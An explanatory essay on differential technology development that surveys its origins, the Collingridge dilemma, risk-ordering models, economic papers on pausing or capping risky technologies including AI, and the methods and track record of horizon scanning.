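# Policy Tools for Steering Technology Development: Defunding, Voluntary Moratoria, Horizon Scanning and Safety Prizes

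## The aim of steering technology and the tools proposed for it

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by delaying dangerous technologies and bringing forward those that protect against them. It changes the order in which technologies arrive, whereas a ban aims to keep a technology from existing at all and general support for science speeds up everything at once. Research funders, regulators, researchers and companies are best placed to try it. Public funders already influence what gets built, whether or not they think of it that way. The United States federal government spends roughly $150 billion a year on research and development (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, 2026), and each choice about where that money goes favours some lines of work over others.

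### Where the idea came from

The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who helped threatened cities to withstand attack, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical. The name is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the ways in which humanity might destroy itself or ruin its prospects for good, and near the end he asked what policy could do about them. (Later accounts, Sandberg's included, often date the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the earlier paper already has both the term and the argument.)

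Bostrom thought that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban is especially likely to be violated when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. A few violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do not undo its benefit, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating machines that can survive in the wild could be the end of humanity. He concluded that policy can instead affect the rate at which technologies develop and possibly their sequence. For biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted developments that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, with an exception for work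 by countries "we identify as responsible".

Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, meaning machine intellect far beyond the human. He wanted it to come early because it could help with every other danger, and its own dangers were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". Many people who now use his framework want to slow advanced AI instead, and Sandberg reports that the question remains widely debated. This disagreement is a reason for caution about the whole strategy, because people can fully accept its principle and still push the same technology in opposite directions.

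Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recast the idea, which a small community had discussed, for ordinary research policy. Its leading example is climate change, where governments both regulated coal and oil and advanced low-emission technologies that could replace them. The paper, which Sandberg co-wrote, proposed doing the same for other risks by considering a whole portfolio of technologies rather than judging each one alone. The summary of the first version called this a "principle" of responsible innovation. The December 2023 revision called it an approach, one way to generate options that decision-makers must then weigh on wider grounds. The approach requires people to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change its timing, and the paper concludes that both are "sometimes viable".

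### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies by their effect on risk. A risk-increasing technology causes serious harm or makes a catastrophe more likely, as a coal-fired power station does through its emissions. A safety technology modifies another technology to lower its risk, for example by capturing the station's carbon dioxide before it escapes. A defensive technology protects people without changing the source of the danger, as a sea wall does when the water rises. A substitute technology, such as solar power, gives similar benefits with less risk.

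The line between safety and defensive technologies is blurry. Sandberg classes seat belts, airbags and crumple zones as defensive on the grounds that they leave the basic car unchanged, though a crumple zone is surely a change to the car. The distinction still matters in practice because a safety technology usually needs the cooperation of whoever builds or runs the dangerous thing, while people at risk can often adopt defensive technologies on their own.

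Nuclear weapons show how much both timing and that cooperation can matter. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its warheads with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Science|Business' *Inside Effective Altruism’s plan to stop science killing us all* (2023), a news report on the Sandbrink paper, relays the paper's point that the same locks would have done more good in the 1940s, because for years a single rogue commander could have started a nuclear war. Sandberg adds that even after the locks became mandatory, the military resented them, installation lagged, and officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

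Critics of the scheme mainly object to where its categories direct attention. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, asked Science|Business where facial recognition would fit. It could count as a risk-increasing technology, since the definition covers slow, insidious harm as well as catastrophe. But Stilgoe worries that people trying to prevent disasters will overlook the harms that the public actually complains about. David Winickoff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, who supports many of the paper's ideas, shares this concern.

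Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so a rule strict enough to block the harmful uses tends to suppress the beneficial ones too. The label alone settles little, because virtually all technologies could qualify for it, as *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* therefore treats the concern as a spectrum, but acknowledges that placing a project on it is hard. Nuclear weapons depended on metallurgy, for example, yet early metallurgists could hardly have suspected it. Sandbrink has suggested a rule that requires less foresight, a "dual use tiebreaker". A bioscience funder choosing between projects would favour the one less easily turned to military or offensive ends.

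### The technology completion conjecture

Scientists often call proposals like these futile, on the grounds that if something can be built, somebody will build it. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated this idea more carefully as the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Neglecting a line of research does not block the capability forever, because researchers may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that very little effort is needed.

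Bostrom did not present this conjecture as a certainty. It would be false if some physically possible capability were too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. It would also be false if people never developed some important technology that they could have developed, while research elsewhere continued.

More importantly, the conjecture does not cover when a technology will arrive. The futility objection depends on the stronger claim that when one funder withdraws, others will do the same work about as soon and with about the same results. Bostrom rejected that claim in *Superintelligence*, and *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject assembled from his and others' writings, reproduces the passage. He argued that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can alter all of these. He also noted that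 researchers almost never use the futility argument against an increase in their budgets, although it applies equally to increases.

One explanation Bostrom offered is bias. The other concerns a technology that gives a small benefit *B* to its inventors and the country that sponsors them, but imposes a larger total harm *H* on everybody. Each country may reason that *H* will happen regardless, so it might as well collect *B*. Bostrom's caricature of this attitude to a doomsday device ends, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" The reasoning is valid only if abstaining has no effect on *H*. If abstaining delays *H* by several years, and somebody uses those years to prepare, it may be worth more than *B*.

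The historical order of inventions also looks less fixed than the objection implies. Some dependencies are strict (telescopes needed clear glass), but many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and some go unused long after people understand them. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come before, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the worst of the epidemics that followed European contact. That example is speculative, but there is a firmer one today. Large quantum computers would break nearly all the encryption now in use, and cryptographers, anticipating this, have been developing replacements before such machines exist. Quantum computing can continue as long as the replacements are in place first. How much risk a given change of order removes has to be calculated, and outright bans have a mixed record,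 so neither the conjecture nor the reply to it settles any particular case.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Someone with the power to change the order of technologies still has to know which ones to move. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that this knowledge tends to come too late. While a technology is young, society can still change its course but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Firms have invested, users have adjusted their lives, and both will resist change. Sandbrink and colleagues require both foresight and influence over timing, which Collingridge said rarely occur together.

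Foresight can fail badly even among people whose job is to spot military uses and who have every incentive to do so. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that officials saw no significant military value in the work and that military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

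Yet the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on several decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the tension between knowledge and control is widespread but very uneven. New technologies often cause harm through known mechanisms. For example, regulators who have never seen a particular engine still know what combustion puts into the air. In other cases, control can compensate for poor knowledge. Collingridge thought civilian nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, but the article counts it among the successes, because operators built in several layers of protection and because the danger is confined to a small number of facilities under technically competent management. The hard cases involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people and governments react, and capabilities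 too broad for anyone to define precisely.

Sandberg reaches a similar view by considering how well dangers can be predicted. They are easier to foresee when they come from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be more powerful than any chemical explosive. An experiment that makes a dangerous virus spread more easily carries an obvious risk of accident and misuse. He expects the strategy to work least well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are mixed and indirect.

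Collingridge thought technology could be steered despite his dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with his remedies, most of which do not require accurate prediction. He advised keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on one, and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. On that view, a substitute technology is worth having even before anyone has proved that the technology it could replace is dangerous.

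### Four tools

The Sandbrink paper urges policymakers and scientists to consider a range of instruments, four of which recur in discussions of the idea. Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Defunding means ending or withholding money for a line of research without making it illegal. A voluntary moratorium is a pause that researchers or companies agree to observe without legal compulsion. Prizes and purchase commitments reward people who produce safer technology.

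| Tool | Who acts | What they change | Slows or speeds work | What they need to know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Governments, funders, research institutes | What decision-makers know, and how early | Neither directly | Where to look and which signs matter |
| Defunding | Public and private funders | The money available for a line of research | Slows | Which research leads to harm, and who else might pay for it |
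| Voluntary moratorium | Researchers or companies | Whether they continue certain work for a time | Slows | What to stop, who can do it, and when to resume |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Governments, philanthropists, companies | The reward for a safer technology | Speeds | What a successful solution would look like |

Horizon scanning addresses the knowledge problem in the Collingridge dilemma by trying to identify a technology's effects early, but it achieves nothing unless somebody then uses one of the other tools. Defunding and moratoria gain time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast society should scale up a risky technology, describes that rationale as widespread among the leading AI laboratories and shows how to model it. In the model, a harmful technology becomes safe at a rate λ(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the scale of its use and *t* is time. The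 rate never rises as *l* grows. If harms are harder to fix at large scale, time gained while a technology is still used on a small scale is more useful than the same time gained later.

Slowing work down requires more people to agree than speeding it up does. Sandberg draws here on the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that arises when any one actor can take a step that affects everybody. Suppose twenty laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment, all of them mean well, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so restraint works only if every laboratory holds back. The same arithmetic helps a protective technology, since one willing funder out of twenty can be enough to start the work, though starting it does not guarantee a result. Sandberg also expects opposition wherever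 new money for safety appears to come out of somebody else's budget.

Funders can pay for protective work in two ways. Push funding pays for research effort, usually through a grant, and the researcher keeps the money even if the project fails. Pull funding pays only for a result. The simplest kind is a prize. Another is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a stated specification once it exists. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* cites a 2009 commitment for pneumococcal vaccines as the landmark example, and funders have since adapted the model to carbon removal and AI hardware. Defunding mostly means withdrawing push funding.

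Pull funding moves the risk of failure from the funder to those doing the work, but it requires the funder to know more at the outset. Clancy and colleagues give the example of pandemics, where a grant programme can simply call for work on preparedness, while a prize might need a target as exact as a universal vaccine at least 75 per cent effective against two genera of coronavirus. If the target is too vague, the funder may pay for solutions that do not meet the need. A vague target also lets the funder refuse payment by claiming that the work fell short, and firms that foresee this will put in less effort from the start.

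## How changing the order of technologies changes risk

The benefit of reordering technologies depends mostly on how long a danger exists before people can protect themselves from it. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives *g* years before the defence against it. Suppose also that it carries a hazard *h* during those years, the yearly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred already, and that the hazard falls to zero once the defence is ready. The chance of getting through the gap without a catastrophe is then exp(−*hg*), so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*hg*).

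The numbers below are invented. The hazard is 2 per cent a year throughout, and the gap starts out at ten years.

| Change | Gap in years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18% |
| Danger delayed by 3 years | 7 | 13% |
| Defence brought forward by 4 years | 6 | 11% |
| Both | 3 | 6% |

Each year cut from the gap lowers the chance by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, whether the dangerous technology arrives later or the defence arrives earlier. A funder who cares only about this risk should fund whichever change costs less per year cut. If the defence arrives first, there is no gap, which is what cryptographers hope to achieve against quantum computers.

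Slowing all research equally has the opposite effect. At half speed, the gap between the two technologies doubles to 20 years and the chance of catastrophe rises to 33 per cent.

The model is crude because real hazards tend to grow as a technology gets cheaper and spreads, and few defences are complete. Sandberg notes that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late to a finished system, so even the date of a defence can be misleading. The risk also depends on how long the technology is delayed worldwide. If a funder stops paying for three years but other laboratories make up two of those years, the gap shrinks by one year and the chance falls only to 16 per cent.

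### When the defence needs the danger

The table assumes that defenders work at full speed while the dangerous technology is delayed. Often they cannot, because some of their work requires that technology to exist. If this work accounts for a share *k* of defensive progress, each year of delay produces only 1 − *k* years of ordinary progress, and a delay of *d* years closes the gap by (1 − *k*)*d* years.

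With *k* at one half, the three-year delay in the example shortens the gap by a year and a half, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 18 per cent to 16 rather than 13. With *k* at 1, the delay postpones the gap without shortening it, so the risk stays the same. If half of the ten years' work cannot start until the danger exists, five years of exposure remain however long the delay lasts, and the chance of catastrophe never drops below about 10 per cent. Only doing the remaining work faster would shorten those five years.

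Much of the disagreement about delaying technologies is about *k*. For encryption it is close to zero, since cryptographers know what a large quantum computer could do and can design against it without having one. It is much higher for car safety, which Sandberg gives as a case where a technology spread slowly enough for people to observe its effects and respond. Two people can agree on the hazard and the length of the gap but disagree about a pause because one of them thinks defenders would be idle during it.

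The value of *k* also changes with time, because defenders may learn from a weaker version of the danger. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and has called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, argues that safety research yields much more with current models than it did with earlier ones. If he is right, a pause several years ago would have achieved less than the same pause now.

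### What a delay costs

Most dangerous technologies are also useful. Let *B* be the benefit that people lose in each year of delay and *L* the loss from a catastrophe, in the same units. Ignoring discounting, a delay of *d* years is worthwhile when the fall in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by *L*, exceeds *Bd*.

In the example, three years of delay lower the chance of catastrophe by 5.1 percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe would do more harm than losing about 59 years of the technology's benefits. This threshold rises to about 120 years when *k* is 0.5 and about 600 years when *k* is 0.9. The length of the delay hardly affects these thresholds, because the benefits lost and the risk avoided grow almost in proportion. Delay is not worthwhile for a medical technique whose worst accident would wipe out a decade of its benefits, but it may be for a technology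 that could kill much of humanity, even when *k* is high. Bringing the defence forward by four years costs research money but has the considerable advantage that nobody has to give up *B*.

Delaying a technology may also delay protection against other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimated this effect for superintelligent AI. It found that a one-year delay would lower the risk from AI by about 1 per cent and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001 per cent. Including nuclear war did not change the conclusion, because the paper used an estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century for the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent figure, which nobody can measure, and it holds only if the other dangers are ones like asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. It could be reversed if there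 were another new and very hazardous technology that AI might help to control.

### Waiting to find out

Economists have also studied the case where nobody yet knows whether a technology is dangerous, but time helps to settle it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, in which case some sectors that have already switched will be unable to go back.

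Society initially assigns probability μ to a disaster coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so each year without a disaster multiplies the odds that one is coming by exp(−λ). In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40.

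A planner who wants to maximise output net of damage should switch a sector to the new technology when the sector's immediate gain exceeds μλη times the damage a disaster would do to that sector if it were trapped, where η is the chance of being trapped. The least harmful sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow as μ falls. The switch takes about 40 years to complete when the new technology raises annual growth from 2 per cent to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years when it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

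In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. They assume that the harm grows with the technology's power, so faster growth increases the damage it could do. Faster growth also means that a short delay gives up less relative to the value of everything that comes later. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

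The slow switch follows from two assumptions. The first is that a sector risks being trapped with the new technology. Without that risk (η = 0), every sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive and drop it if disaster struck. The second is that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification because people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that trying the technology in a few sectors might be better if people learn more by using it. This is the same problem as with *k*, but for knowledge of the danger instead of defences against it. Their model is also about using a technology that already exists, so it supports gradual deployment more directly than it supports delaying research.

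Private firms in the model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this. If a government cannot set taxes by sector, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, drops the assumption that learning about a technology is independent of its use. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. Scaling up and waiting both provide evidence about which it is, but scaling up risks making a harmful technology permanent, and waiting postpones the gains from a good one. Some side effects appear only after the technology has been used enough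 and enough time has passed.

The regulator may know less than the firm, and the firm's interests differ from society's because it suffers less of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should set a hard cap on the technology's scale in each period. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything, but cannot exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It raises the cap as reassuring evidence comes in. Bad news can keep the cap from rising, but the cap never falls because scaling is irreversible.

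This rule gives the best worst-case result across everything the firm might know and every preference the model allows it to have. If the firm reaches the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops earlier, it must have learned something bad enough to deter an actor more willing to take risks than society is, so society should also want it to stop. Either way, the expected outcome is at least as good as under direct control by the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through, which matters because governments can seldom bind their successors.

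The proof holds only if the firm is at least as eager to scale as society would be with the same information. If fear of lawsuits made firms too timid, they might hold back a good technology, and a cap could not fix this. The regulator must also be able to observe how far the firm has scaled and enforce the limit. Most importantly for policy, the theorem establishes what form the cap should take but not how high to set it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature because, by their account, more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. A regulator using the right form of cap could have made the same mistake by setting it too low.

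### When slower progress means longer exposure

The gap model showed that slowing all technologies can add risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this into a general argument against slowing technology for the sake of survival. The argument starts with "state risk", the danger of living at a given level of technology, such as a world that has nuclear weapons. If each level has its own yearly hazard, total risk is the sum of each level's hazard multiplied by the years spent there. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level and so lowers total risk, provided that the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed.

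Stopping progress altogether is the worst choice in this model because it keeps the annual risk of catastrophe at its current level. Even a 0.1 per cent annual risk adds up to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard can eventually fall because safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a rational government gives up more consumption for protection. Risk then rises at first and falls later, as pollution has done in some countries. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough with wealth. In their simulation, with a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by only roughly 0.7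 of a percentage point.

The argument assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard is *A* multiplied by *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the danger that remains after safety measures. Technology grows as *A* = (1 + *t*)^*a*, but safety measures improve with time rather than with technology, so *x* = (1 + *t*)⁻². If *a* is 0.5, the hazard over all future time adds up to 2 and humanity survives with a probability of 14 per cent. If technology speeds up so that *a* is 1.5, the sum is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. In the gap model, this corresponds to bringing the danger forward without the defence.

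The paper is therefore a poor argument against differential technology development, though people could easily read it as one. It says that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. It does count against slowing progress in general, but its result assumes that policy responds sensibly to danger, and it acknowledges that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn that result.

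The conclusion weakens further if the danger comes from introducing a new technology rather than from living with it afterwards. Under this kind of risk, called transition risk, each new technology carries a one-time chance of disaster. If that chance is the same no matter when the technology is introduced or how many others are introduced alongside it, changing the pace doesn't change the risk, and the only way to avoid it is never to introduce the technology. Order can still matter, because a defence may help only if it is ready beforehand.

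Rapid progress adds risk directly if taking many steps at once is more dangerous than taking the same steps one at a time. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may well be high. According to a passage quoted in a newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite where haste makes steps more dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

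### How productive the extra time is

A delay lowers risk only if people use the time to build protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds this point into a model of AI development that includes both state risk and transition risk. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger systems and research on safety. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later system. A short pause lowers total risk when *mA* is greater than *w*, where *m* is the protective knowledge gained per month, *A* here is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of running the current system during the pause.

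The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are judgments and not estimates. In it, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses control. Other forecasts of such a catastrophe are much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so waiting a month is clearly worthwhile. By month 16, the current system is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that a month's pause would add risk.

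Gan also tested the objection that safety researchers should wait for better systems to study. In this scenario, a year's pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15. If half of what researchers learn early loses its value by the end, the pause cuts it only to about 31 per cent. If safety research also becomes three times as productive as systems improve, the best time to pause is the tenth month, but waiting until then gives a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at the start. Greater productivity later was not enough by itself to justify waiting.

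If safety research achieves nothing, some policies that would otherwise lower the chance of catastrophe raise it instead. Limiting capability research to a small share of computing power raises the chance by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous system. Requiring the laboratory to do its research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows the last and most hazardous stretch. A year's complete pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later passes through the dangerous levels faster. The pause loses this benefit, and may do harm, if catching up rapidly makes each step more dangerous.

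Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and this uncertainty increases what customers lose when a regulator limits risk. Gan calculated those losses under policies that guarantee both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes, the smallest loss under the kind of policy Gan studied is 4 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, though about half the value over the first two. If the regulator can be sure of only 69 per cent of that productivity, the smallest loss rises to 13 per cent over five years, and customers get nothing for the first two and a half.

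## Horizon scanning: finding risky technologies early

Horizon scanning is an attempt to recognise dangerous technologies sooner, so that people can delay them or speed up the defences against them. The best-documented method comes from conservation biology and grew out of a failure to foresee the effects of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed the environmental harms, which became apparent only much later. William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, thought they might have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. The first scan followed in 2009, and a panel has met every year since, on an annual budget of £9,000 in 2019.

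*Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, defines horizon scanning more narrowly than people often do, as identifying issues that are still at the margins of current thinking. This definition excludes watch lists of near-term threats and surveys of hot topics.

### How a scan works

Sutherland's scans adapt the Delphi technique, in which experts score a set of questions privately, learn what the others think, and score again. Two groups with many Cambridge members used the same approach for bioengineering. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describe their procedures in detail. The latest conservation scan is *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues).

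| | Bioengineering 2017 | Bioengineering 2020 | Conservation 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 38, of whom 25 attended the workshop | 26 |
| Topics scored in the first round | 70 | 83 | 88 |
| Topics discussed | 34 | 41 | 35 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 | 15 |

A scan begins with each participant submitting two to five candidate topics from their own work or from colleagues. Participants in the 2026 conservation scan consulted about 700 people. Topics need to be about equally broad, because a vague one such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many narrower ones and tends to outscore them while giving decision-makers very little information. Wintle and colleagues therefore sent participants one example written at five levels of detail. Dual-use research in general was too broad, a single symposium on it was too narrow, and changes in the regulation of one kind of dual-use experiment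 were about right.

Participants then score every topic alone and in confidence, on a scale of up to 1,000 that combines novelty, plausibility and likely impact. People use such scales differently, so the bioengineering scans converted each score to a *z*-score by subtracting that participant's average and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. This stops generous markers from having more influence than harsh ones. The conservation scan uses ranks instead, and sends out the list in three different orders because people tire as they work down it.

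Roughly the top half of the topics go forward to a workshop. Beforehand, participants act as "cynics" by researching topics they did not propose. In the 2020 scan, each topic had at least two cynics, and its proposer could not speak until three other people had. The organisers also secretly asked two participants to argue against the prevailing view. After about ten minutes on each topic, everyone scored it again in private. The group did not try to reach a consensus, because people tend to give way to more forceful members when they know the group must agree.

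Discussion changed the result a great deal. Of the final 20 topics in 2020, 11 had been outside the top 20 after the first round, including four of the eventual top five. This is good evidence that discussion changes opinions, though it doesn't prove that it makes them more accurate. An experiment in the same scan may be more useful to people looking for dangers. The organisers privately encouraged two of the 38 participants to propose more speculative topics, and those two supplied four of the final 20. This suggests that experts normally keep some of their stranger ideas to themselves, even when their colleagues would take those ideas seriously.

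The last step is to give the list to someone who can act on it, and the published methods cover this step least. The scans appear as journal articles. Wintle and colleagues call a scan only a first step, and would ideally follow it with an exercise to work out what a particular agency might do. The conservation panel partly addresses this problem by including likely recipients of the list. Its 2026 members came from organisations including Natural England, the Environment Agency and the British Parliament's science office.

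### How accurate scans have been

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland's group reviewed its first scan by tracking the 15 topics of 2009 through the scientific literature and the news media. Five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged. The success rate is either a third or nearly three-quarters, depending on whether a moderate effect counts. Sutherland and Ockendon take the generous view and write that almost all the topics had grown in importance.

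In this review, a topic is a hit if it became prominent and had effects, good or bad. Synthetic meat counts, although it may well help wildlife. A funder deciding which technologies to delay also needs to know whether their effects are likely to be harmful.

The warning may also change the outcome. The 2016 conservation scan raised the prospect of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreated, and an international agreement that prevents such fishing for at least 16 years took effect in 2021. If the scan helped bring about the agreement, its warning succeeded, but a tally of predicted harms that came true would count it as a false alarm. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

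Horizon scans are also weak on timing, which matters for a strategy that depends on the order in which technologies arrive. The 2017 bioengineering scan predicted that human genome editing would become relevant within five years, and within that time the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. But it put vaccine platforms and similar technologies for responding to pandemics more than ten years away, and less than three years later developers were adapting such platforms to make COVID-19 vaccines. The panel had picked the right subject, but a funder who relied on its date would have started far too late.

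None of these results measures what the scans missed. A review of 15 listed topics can show how many of them mattered, but not how many of the decade's important developments were on the list. A panel could be right about all 15 and still overlook the most harmful development. To count misses, a reviewer would need to draw up a separate list of developments that proved harmful and compare it with the topics the panel considered. Kemp and colleagues published the anonymous score sheets for all 83 of their topics, so a reviewer could check what became of the ones they rejected, although the sheets would not include dangers that nobody proposed.

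Horizon scans miss some risks by design. The 2026 conservation scan normally excludes a topic if more than 55 per cent of participants have heard of it, and it set aside six topics on funding cuts because the cuts were already happening. These exclusions make sense in a search for unfamiliar topics, but they mean governments need another way to monitor well-known dangers.

The results also depend on who takes part. The 2017 and 2020 bioengineering lists differ substantially. The second scan used a wider definition of the field, but only two of its 20 topics fall outside the earlier definition, so the change in definition explains little of the difference. Half of the participants were new, and research had moved on. Separating these two influences would require running two panels at the same time, which would be a cheap and informative test. Sutherland and Ockendon have particularly struggled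 to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies, who are the people most needed in a scan for technological risks.

Kemp and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence. A review of a long-running Delphi exercise on the health sector found it accurate on 14 of 18 issues, and their scoring method did well against prediction markets in early studies. They also cite the old criticism that Delphi gives people unjustified confidence in subjective judgements. Tests like these show whether a panel can answer the questions it is given, but they don't address the main worry about dangerous technology, which is that nobody will ask the right question.

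### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scan will produce mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose a panel considers 500 technologies, 5 of which are dangerous. It flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones (4) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest (about 50). A flagged technology then has only about a 7 per cent chance of being dangerous. These rates are invented. Measuring them for a real scan would require a count of the dangerous technologies it missed, which the reviews lack.

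The flag raises the odds of danger eightfold, but only from 1:99 to 8:99.

A government that halted work on everything the panel flagged would stop about 12 harmless lines of research for each dangerous one. On average, this would be worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous technology did at least 13 times as much good as halting one line of research does harm. For a technology that could start a pandemic, the benefit may easily be that large. But a second review is usually far less burdensome than a halt and achieves a lot. The table shows what happens if further reviews, each with the same error rates, examine only what the previous one flagged.

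| | Dangerous technologies still on the list | Harmless ones still on the list | Chance that a listed technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| After the scan | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| After a second review | 3.2 | 5 | 39% |
| After a third review | 2.6 | 0.5 | 84% |

Each review also discards some real dangers, and three reviews together discard almost half. The first stage should therefore be lenient, and later stages stricter. The panels in the bioengineering scans did this by discussing about twice as many topics as they meant to keep. If the 2020 panel had taken the top 20 from its first round, it would have lost more than half of its final list.

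The table's figures are also optimistic because they depend on the reviews making independent mistakes. If the same experts read the same papers a second time, they will mostly repeat their errors. A second review is much more useful if it includes new evidence or different people, such as specialists who have tried the experiment in question.

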